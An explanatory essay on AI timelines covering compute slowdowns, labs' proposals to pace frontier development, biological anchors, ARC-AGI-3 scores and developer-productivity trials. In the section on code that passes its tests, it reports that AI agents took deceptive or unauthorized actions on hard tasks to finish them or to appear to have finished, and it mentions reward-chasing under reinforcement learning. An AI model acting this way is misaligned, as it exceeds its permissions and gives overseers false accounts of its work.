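*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown in the growth of compute would affect time horizons. In its model, time horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and spending on compute also produces better algorithms. Horizons and compute had both grown at steady rates since 2019. Given those trends, the model implies that if the growth of compute slows by some percentage, the growth of horizons slows by the same percentage.

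If the growth of compute slows as OpenAI itself projects, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later in the model than it would if the trend simply continued. The delay is so long partly because the old trend was slow, with the length of tasks AI can complete doubling every seven months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, AI would take five years to reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability, and compute would already be growing more slowly by then.

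At the recent rate of doubling every 105 days, the trend would reach the same milestone in November 2027, which leaves less time for a slowdown to delay it. If the growth rate halved from January 2027, the date would move to about September 2028. Halving it only in 2028 wouldn't change the date.

The model also rules out AI improving algorithms by itself without more compute, which many short-timeline forecasts predict. OpenAI's loss figures give some support to the idea that progress can come from elsewhere. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from steps after pretraining. Epoch AI notes in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the 2024 speed-up in its index roughly coincided with the turn to reasoning models and reinforcement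 learning.

Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to AI automation. The loss curve may be inexact because OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact.

Better methods can replace some compute. Nesov thinks new pretraining methods in 2026 had the same effect as about a threefold increase in compute, or eight months of growth at the usual rate. McCandlish says much of the recent progress came from algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He still calls compute an important foundation.

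Reinforcement learning also uses compute, but its returns are harder to judge. OpenAI's early charts for its reasoning model o1 showed scores rising steadily each time the company multiplied the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute force, such as making many more guesses, can produce a similar line. It suggests that o1 may have done better than brute force, but that too little data had been published to tell by how much.

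If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow at about 40% of its present rate, measured in factors of ten. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that growth would be slower than this, though successful automation of research could make it much faster. A halt in compute growth can't stop progress within a year or two, but algorithms would have to improve much faster than they did before 2023 to make up for it completely. Developing new algorithms also requires computing power for experiments, so a shortage could slow those improvements too.

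### Deliberate limits

Companies may also slow down on purpose. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12 that AI companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then global coordination. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call.

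OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month for safety and security work, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

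Amodei then announced firmer steps on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days for every leading company.

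Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic's products shipped on time. Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) that smaller research projects also continued during the delay.

Pachocki's November 22 proposal could have a larger effect. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He did not say what the first limit should be. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on November 30.

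Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it makes a poor limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

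| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. If the two scales are comparable, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of recent gains on the public index.

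According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the measure, and that limiting pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Badly designed reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores in unintended ways. He would rather combine capability scores with tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies.

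Comparing different companies' models is difficult too, because each company measures loss on its own data. Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, where it scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

So far, these measures would barely change a forecast. Six weeks is less than half the time horizon's recent doubling time, and even during a 90-day wait, companies could still do research with their previous models. Cutting compute would do more, but the world's supply of AI computing power doubles about every seven months, so a company that gave up half of its share would only fall back to roughly where it stood seven months earlier.

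A slowdown in the United States would probably slow Chinese companies as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American companies and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It also warns that merely delaying public releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. A binding limit like Pachocki's could delay the most capable models for much longer than any step taken so far, but the companies have not yet agreed on what to measure.

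## Whether superintelligence requires understanding the brain

More computing power will produce superintelligence only with the right kind of program. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and nobody can yet explain how it works. Skeptics often conclude that superintelligence must be far off, but they can mean two different things by this.

Some people who say superintelligence requires understanding the brain mean that engineers can't build a mind until neuroscientists have explained the brain. Neuroscience moves slowly, so if they are right, superintelligence by 2029 is very unlikely. Others mean that AI needs some mechanism that brains have and language models lack, such as a better way of learning from experience. Engineers might find such a mechanism by trial and error, without help from neuroscience, and that could happen next year or in thirty years. Most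 forecasters with short timelines reject both ideas.

### Building AI without copying the brain

The best-known argument for relying on computing power rather than insight into the mind comes from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation have worked best by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and this helps for a while. Then computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that makes better use of it overtakes theirs. Sutton gives the example of the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.

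This is good evidence against programming human knowledge into AI, but weaker evidence against studying the brain. A learning mechanism copied from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, could also be a general method that improves with computation, so Sutton's lesson doesn't count against it. Nor does the lesson show that language models are general enough.

People often compare AI with flight because airplanes fly without flapping their wings, which shows that a machine can do what an animal does in a different way. Watching birds helped the Wright brothers see how twisting the wings could keep an aircraft balanced, but they got much of the rest from wind-tunnel measurements and a light engine. They could also measure lift and see whether their machine flew, whereas AI researchers have no agreed measure of general intelligence, so it is harder for them to tell how close they are to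 achieving it.

AI has borrowed ideas from the study of brains, mostly long ago. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold, and modern networks use a descendant of it. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima based an image-recognition network on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about vision in cats. Yann LeCun later developed a similar design into a practical system for reading handwriting. Reinforcement learning grew partly out of experiments on how animals respond to rewards.

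Other essential parts came from mathematics and engineering. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust each connection in a network, is an application of calculus, and neuroscientists have found no clear equivalent in the brain. Google researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and it spread partly because it runs efficiently on many processors at once. No company has credited a new discovery about brains for the progress from GPT-3 to AI that proves famous theorems. This is strong evidence that neuroscience doesn't have to come first, but weaker evidence that AI can reach superintelligence without any mechanism like the brain's, because the remaining progress might require one.

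### The brain as a measure of computing power

Forecasters such as Moravec have long estimated the brain's computing power without understanding how the brain works. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is the most thorough attempt. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four estimation methods, according to his summary for Open Philanthropy.

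One method counts signals between neurons. If 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's connections each second, and imitating each takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another scales up from parts engineers can already imitate, such as the retina. A third uses physical limits on energy, and a fourth uses the brain's capacity to move information. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that needing more than 10²¹ is unlikely.

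Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built on this in a 2020 draft report about transformative AI, which Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* describes as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". She asked how much computation it took to "train" the human brain, and when a company could afford that much. Epoch AI explains that there is no single obvious way to count this computation, so she used six "biological anchors".

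| Anchor | What it counts | Operations (rough central figure) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback quickly | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with slower feedback | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
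| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She left the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a person's brain performs 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations. If Nesov's figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5 is right, training that model took about 300 times as many as the brain performs in those 32 years.

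Companies have therefore passed the lifetime anchor without producing superintelligence. A higher estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't easily explain this. Even at 10¹⁷ operations a second, a brain would perform only 10²⁶ over the same period, which is still below Nesov's figure for Fable 5. More likely, today's algorithms get less out of each operation than a brain does, or evolution gives a newborn's brain a head start that the calculation leaves out. Either way, current AI differs from the brain in more than computing power. But an inefficient method can still succeed if companies can pay for the extra computing, and Cotra's larger anchors allow for that.

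The computation needed to reach those anchors has fallen as algorithms have improved. Cotra assumed that it would halve every two or three years. Epoch AI later estimated that pretraining algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to about 730-fold over the six years since her report. At that rate, the short-horizon anchor falls from 10³⁰ operations to about 1.4 × 10²⁷, almost exactly Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big run. The match is a coincidence, since every number here could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Still, someone who accepted Cotra's method and updated only this input would now expect transformative AI decades earlier than she did.

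Cotra herself has since shortened her timeline. The website AI Prophecy Index gives her original median as about 2052 and her 2022 update as about 2040. In a discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil in late 2023, she put her median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs at about 2036, though that is a different milestone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that biology can't be used to work out how much computation a different kind of machine will need, because that depends on the algorithm, and nobody knows which algorithm will work. Even the evolutionary anchor, the most generous one, may not be a safe upper limit. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, points out that evolution also had a whole planet to test animals in, and simulating that environment could take far more computation than simulating the brains. In the Cold Takes article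 *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who was Cotra's colleague, accepts most of the criticisms and uses the method only to set rough bounds. These are very rough, because the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. They make it hard to dismiss superintelligence in 2027 on the grounds that it would need too much computation, but give no particular reason to expect it then.

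### What language models may be missing

In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, called for much more research in NeuroAI, which combines neuroscience with AI. They argued that language and games are recent human specialties that rest on older abilities, shared by all animals and refined over 500 million years. Animals move through a changing world, adapt to new situations and use very little energy (a human brain runs on about 20 watts).

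"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a real one. Researchers might test an artificial beaver on building a dam, or an artificial squirrel on jumping through trees. Robots are still far from passing such tests, but an AI could be superintelligent and still be worse than a squirrel at climbing. The stronger version of the argument is that abstract thought depends on these abilities, which evolved earlier, so AI without them will eventually stop improving. AI's recent progress in mathematics is evidence against this, at least for abstract subjects.

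LeCun's own version centers on world models, which predict what will happen next, including the results of the system's own actions. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed training networks to predict an abstract summary of what comes next in a video, rather than every pixel, and then using those predictions to plan. He expects this to work better than predicting words because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.

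LeCun has also argued that language models can't stay on track in long tasks because errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of a fatal error, a model gets through 100 steps only 37% of the time. But models now notice and correct many of their mistakes, so those mistakes aren't fatal. Time horizons of many hours are strong evidence against this argument.

Sutton doubts that language models are the kind of method his essay recommended. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also said that they have no goal to make one answer right and another wrong, and that they don't adjust when something unexpected happens. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson because language models depend on human knowledge.

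Patel asked why experience couldn't be added to a language model. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. Reinforcement learning has since taken language models far beyond their training text in mathematics, which looks like the combination Patel had in mind. But Sutton had already said that mathematics is different, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn facts about the world by observation. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, finds Sutton's hypothesis about a better architecture reasonable but thinks he uses words such as "goal" differently from common usage.

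### Learning from few examples

The clearest measurable difference between brains and language models is how much data they need. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, at 2,000 an hour. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models were trained on 27 trillion fragments of text, about 135,000 times as much. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks self-driving cars needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience with the physical world.

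One common reply is that evolution did the brain's pretraining. Patel answers that the genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading AI model take up terabytes, so evolution could have stored a good learning method in the genome but not that much knowledge. Another reply, close to LeCun's estimate, is that children take in huge amounts of data through their eyes. But people blind from birth have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so visual data can't explain most of the difference.

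Larger models also learn more from each example, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as a leading model has parameters. Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study to show why size alone isn't enough:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. In an efficiently trained model, the term with *N* is about 0.82 times as large as the term with *D*. An infinitely large model would make the *N* term vanish, so the *D* term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. *D* could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. If the formula holds, no increase in model size can close a 135,000-fold gap. A better training method could change the formula, and brain-inspired researchers want to find one.

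AI's poor sample efficiency is a proven weakness in training, but it is less clear that AI must overcome it to reach superintelligence. A company trains a model once and then runs millions of copies, so even very inefficient training for each skill can be worth the expense. This works well for common tasks, such as ordinary programming, which models can be trained on in advance, but badly for rare or new ones. Frontier science consists largely of new problems, yet AI has solved some of the hardest in mathematics.

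### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

The most radical case for a missing mechanism is Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and that no amount of further training will give them. Byrnes cites the human cortex as proof that this core exists, describing it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. He reasons that the design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. Human brains have barely changed since people lived on the savannah, yet people have since invented farming, computers and rockets.

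The core of this argument is sound, because brains prove that some algorithm can learn far more efficiently than today's AI. That doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence by a less efficient route, and Byrnes says he isn't arguing for that belief in the essay. In the comments, one reader who has modeled the brain suspects that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that AI lacks an equivalent of the older regions underneath. If so, AGI might be a language model with some extra parts. Others object that the brain's algorithm may be far more complicated than Byrnes thinks.

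According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected an age of research to follow from 2026. On his view, progress requires new ideas, but they needn't come from studying the brain.

### A claimed proof that learning can't produce human-like AI

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any practical amount of time. Their article, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, describes a hypothetical engineer who can use any learning method and as many perfect examples of human behavior as she has time to collect. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves like a human in new situations noticeably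 more often than chance.

The proof shows that a fast, reliable way of doing this would also solve a problem that mathematicians believe no fast method can solve. That problem is to tell whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or every short program does little better than guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the engineer's task is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with the size of the task that no realistic computer could finish it.

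Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He argued that the proof shows that no method can quickly learn every possible pattern of behavior, but not that human behavior is one of the hard patterns. To repair it, van Rooij and colleagues would need a precise definition of "human-like" and an account of which patterns real learning methods find easily.

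Guerzhoy's objection is decisive because a problem that is intractable in general can still be solvable in the cases that arise in practice. Finding the shortest route through many cities is intractable in general, for example, but software has found the shortest route through tens of thousands of them because real maps aren't the worst case. Even if the proof were repaired, it would be about imitating human behavior, which superintelligence doesn't require.

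### ARC-AGI-3

Language models that couldn't learn anything unfamiliar would fail at new games with no instructions. François Chollet, an AI researcher and longtime critic of relying on scale, designed his ARC-AGI tests around this idea. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. The best models now score 98.5% on the first version and about 96% on the harder second one.

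*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. To check that two games really differed, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

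A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The launch version squared the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that took 100 actions on a level where the human benchmark was 10 got only 1% for that level. A model could therefore score below 1% overall even if it solved more than 1% of the levels. Scores still rose very fast.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
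|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from its *Results* page. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the dispute over test setups that began in July. Zvi gives the standard score for Fable 5.2.

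In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and software condenses the history when it gets long. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers distrust the adapted scores because those scores depend on a company's own software. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to pass under standard conditions.

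The adapted setup still seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't lose their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted one, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The lower scores therefore mostly reflect a memory problem rather than an inability to figure out the games.

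Before launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions used by those who finished each level. In the adapted setup, Astra beat that median on 96% of levels and used about 52% fewer actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games. As it played, Astra also made up a compact algebra for its notes, which it used to record the positions of objects, the rules and its planned moves. This looks a lot like the world model that Sutton and LeCun think language models lack, although it covers only a very small world.

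Skeptics should take this result seriously because Chollet said in advance that rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* relays this view, which dates from when the best models scored under 1%. At launch, ARC Prize had written that highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovation was still well out of reach for machines. Within six months, AI could adapt efficiently at least to new games of this kind, without changing its parameters as it played and without any known breakthrough in neuroscience.

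Training on similar games may explain some of the improvement. ARC Prize believes that companies' models learned the first two tests partly this way, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' color codes in its reasoning although they weren't in the prompt. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games differ more from the public ones than in the earlier tests, but a company could still generate thousands of its own games for training.

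A high score on one ARC test doesn't guarantee a high score on another. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on the second test, but 72.4% and 2.6% on the third, though differences in setup might account for part of the gap. A high score also doesn't require general intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a specialized network with 75 million parameters, trained in about four hours on one chip, that solved about 76% of the first test's public tasks and can't do much else.

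The small network also shows that good design can replace a lot of scale on a narrow problem. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, go further and use no neural network. Their program, based on ideas from cognitive science, scored 13% on the second test's public tasks for a few thousandths of a cent per task. This is impressive for the price, but the leading general models score seven times as high, so the evidence so far favors the bitter lesson.

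The ARC-AGI-3 results therefore refute the strong claim that systems built on language models can't learn unfamiliar rules from a little experience. They leave open whether these systems can do so in less tidy settings, because people can finish each game in about 20 minutes, the rules never change, and every game has a definite solution. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra AGI, and it compares systems with the median volunteer, not the best one.

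### Learning on the job

Employees usually get much better at a job over their first six months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it keeps what it learned in one task only if it or its user saves notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that companies don't simply keep training each model as it works because new learning overwrites old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the cortex changes slowly.

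Anthropic's Amodei said in 2025 that the problem might not be as hard as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic with only a few weeks of the year left, since Patel still listed the lack of such learning among AI's basic weaknesses in November.

Companies may be able to work around models' limited ability to learn on the job. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes their bet that a model can keep six months of experience in its context, the text it can take into account at once. At 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days comes to about 2 million words, only a few times what some models can already accept. But an AI agent that reads code and looks at screens processes far more data than that, and a model may not use everything in its context well. ARC-AGI-3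 provides encouraging evidence for the bet over short periods, but no evidence about whether it would work over months.

Patel also points to computer use, where progress has been slow even though a program can easily check results, such as whether an order went through. He thinks this is because companies can't let a thousand copies of an AI practice on the same real website, as they can on a copy of some software. Running a business or building a factory can't be reset and repeated thousands of times either. If AI has to master such work, learning from few examples will matter much more than it does in mathematics.

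Sutton is now trying to solve the problem directly. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, he and colleagues led by Shibhansh Dohare trained networks on thousands of small image tasks in a row. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, and eventually did about as well as a far simpler kind of model. Networks remained able to learn when the researchers regularly reset a few little-used units, a method they call continual backpropagation.

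In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that forgetting is "totally curable" with related ideas and that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build a trillion-parameter network that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. His confidence goes well beyond the published experiments, which used much smaller networks and studied the loss of the ability to learn, a different problem from forgetting.

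### If a mechanism is missing

Byrnes thinks superintelligence could arrive very suddenly, although a missing mechanism would normally be a reason to expect it later. Once someone finds the right algorithm and it does anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. The jump wouldn't require AI to improve itself. He guesses that training a human-level system would take about one gaming graphics card. Trends in test scores and data centers would give little warning, because they track a different kind of AI.

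Byrnes's numbers rest on his own opinions about what the brain computes, and nobody has built a system like the one he describes. One of his readers argues that if language models fail, there is no strong reason to expect a much better method within ten years, since neuroscientists have looked for the brain's algorithm for so long. Another replies that experiments using as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime have only recently become cheap. A training run of 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Still, that reader doubts that such reasons alone could justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years from June 2025, so his theory gives little support to a forecast of 2027 or 2028.

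Language models might also find the missing algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects them to be merely a useful tool, like a search engine. But his example of an idea that might be simple and still take people a very long time to find was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and AI found one 17 months later. His comparison now favors his opponents, but it has an important limit. A computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a researcher has to train networks with a promising learning algorithm to find out whether it works.

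## Controlled tests of AI on research and paid work

To find a better learning algorithm, AI would need programming skill and good judgment about which experiments to run. Researchers have tested both, along with AI's ability to do paid work for clients. In a controlled test, they compare AI with a baseline, such as the same programmers working without AI or human experts on the same budget. Unlike rising benchmark scores, these comparisons can show whether AI speeds up people's work.

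### The 2025 developer trial

METR ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew. On average they had spent five years on their project, which had more than a million lines of code. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside a code editor.

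Programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI but were otherwise decent judges of their own work, since their estimates for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

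Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and it slowed people down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier trial by other researchers, programmers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI.

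The trial was small, and the models in it are long out of date. Its finding about self-assessment matters more now. People who had just spent many hours using AI were wrong about its effect by 39 percentage points, and much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research consists of similar impressions. Measures of output can also mislead. The programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

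### The selection problem in the follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| Programmers | AI tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them, in the second trial | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
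| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers seem to have gone from being slower with AI to being faster with it, but both of the newer intervals include zero. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter still describes the data as suggesting a "material acceleration". The intervals alone don't support that claim, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which gave METR another reason to believe in a speed-up.

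Some refused to take part because the coin toss would have made them do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people too. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

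The missing tasks could have made the measured saving much too low. Suppose programmers held back a tenth of their work, and AI would have cut the time for it by 90%, as in the 20-hour example. If AI saved 4% on everything else, the true saving would be about 13%, roughly three times what the trial measured. The logged hours were also unreliable, because some programmers ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else.

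A reanalysis gives some support to the skeptics. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest estimated speed-up for any programmer was 25%. AI therefore seems to have helped less than programmers expected on the tasks they submitted, but the reanalysis can't show how much it helped with the tasks they withheld.

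METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or ones in which each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but even more enthusiasts might refuse to join. This kind of trial therefore gets harder to run as AI gets more useful. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, and neither trial so far shows how much they help.

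### Code that passes its tests

The programmers in these trials had to satisfy the other people who run their projects. Most coding benchmarks set a lower standard, because they only check whether a program passes automatic tests. METR had maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, review AI-written code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) reports that the maintainers rejected about half of it for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. Becker and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2025 that AI agents working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and important tests.

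Claude Mythos Preview has a 16-hour time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time on METR's tasks. If maintainers would also reject half of that successful work, only a quarter of its work at that length would be acceptable. But some rejections are for minor problems. Human programmers also revise their code after review, and an AI agent could probably add missing documentation if asked.

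Cheating is harder to fix. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes agents that routinely took deceptive or unauthorized actions on hard tasks, either to finish them or to appear to have finished. An automatic test can count this as success unless someone checks how the agent got its result.

The same report describes AI agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress was easy to verify. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent.

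### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architectural drawing, game development and data analysis. Human professionals had already completed the projects for pay, taking a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Human evaluators, rather than an automatic scorer, then compare the two results and decide whether the agent's work is at least as good from a client's point of view.

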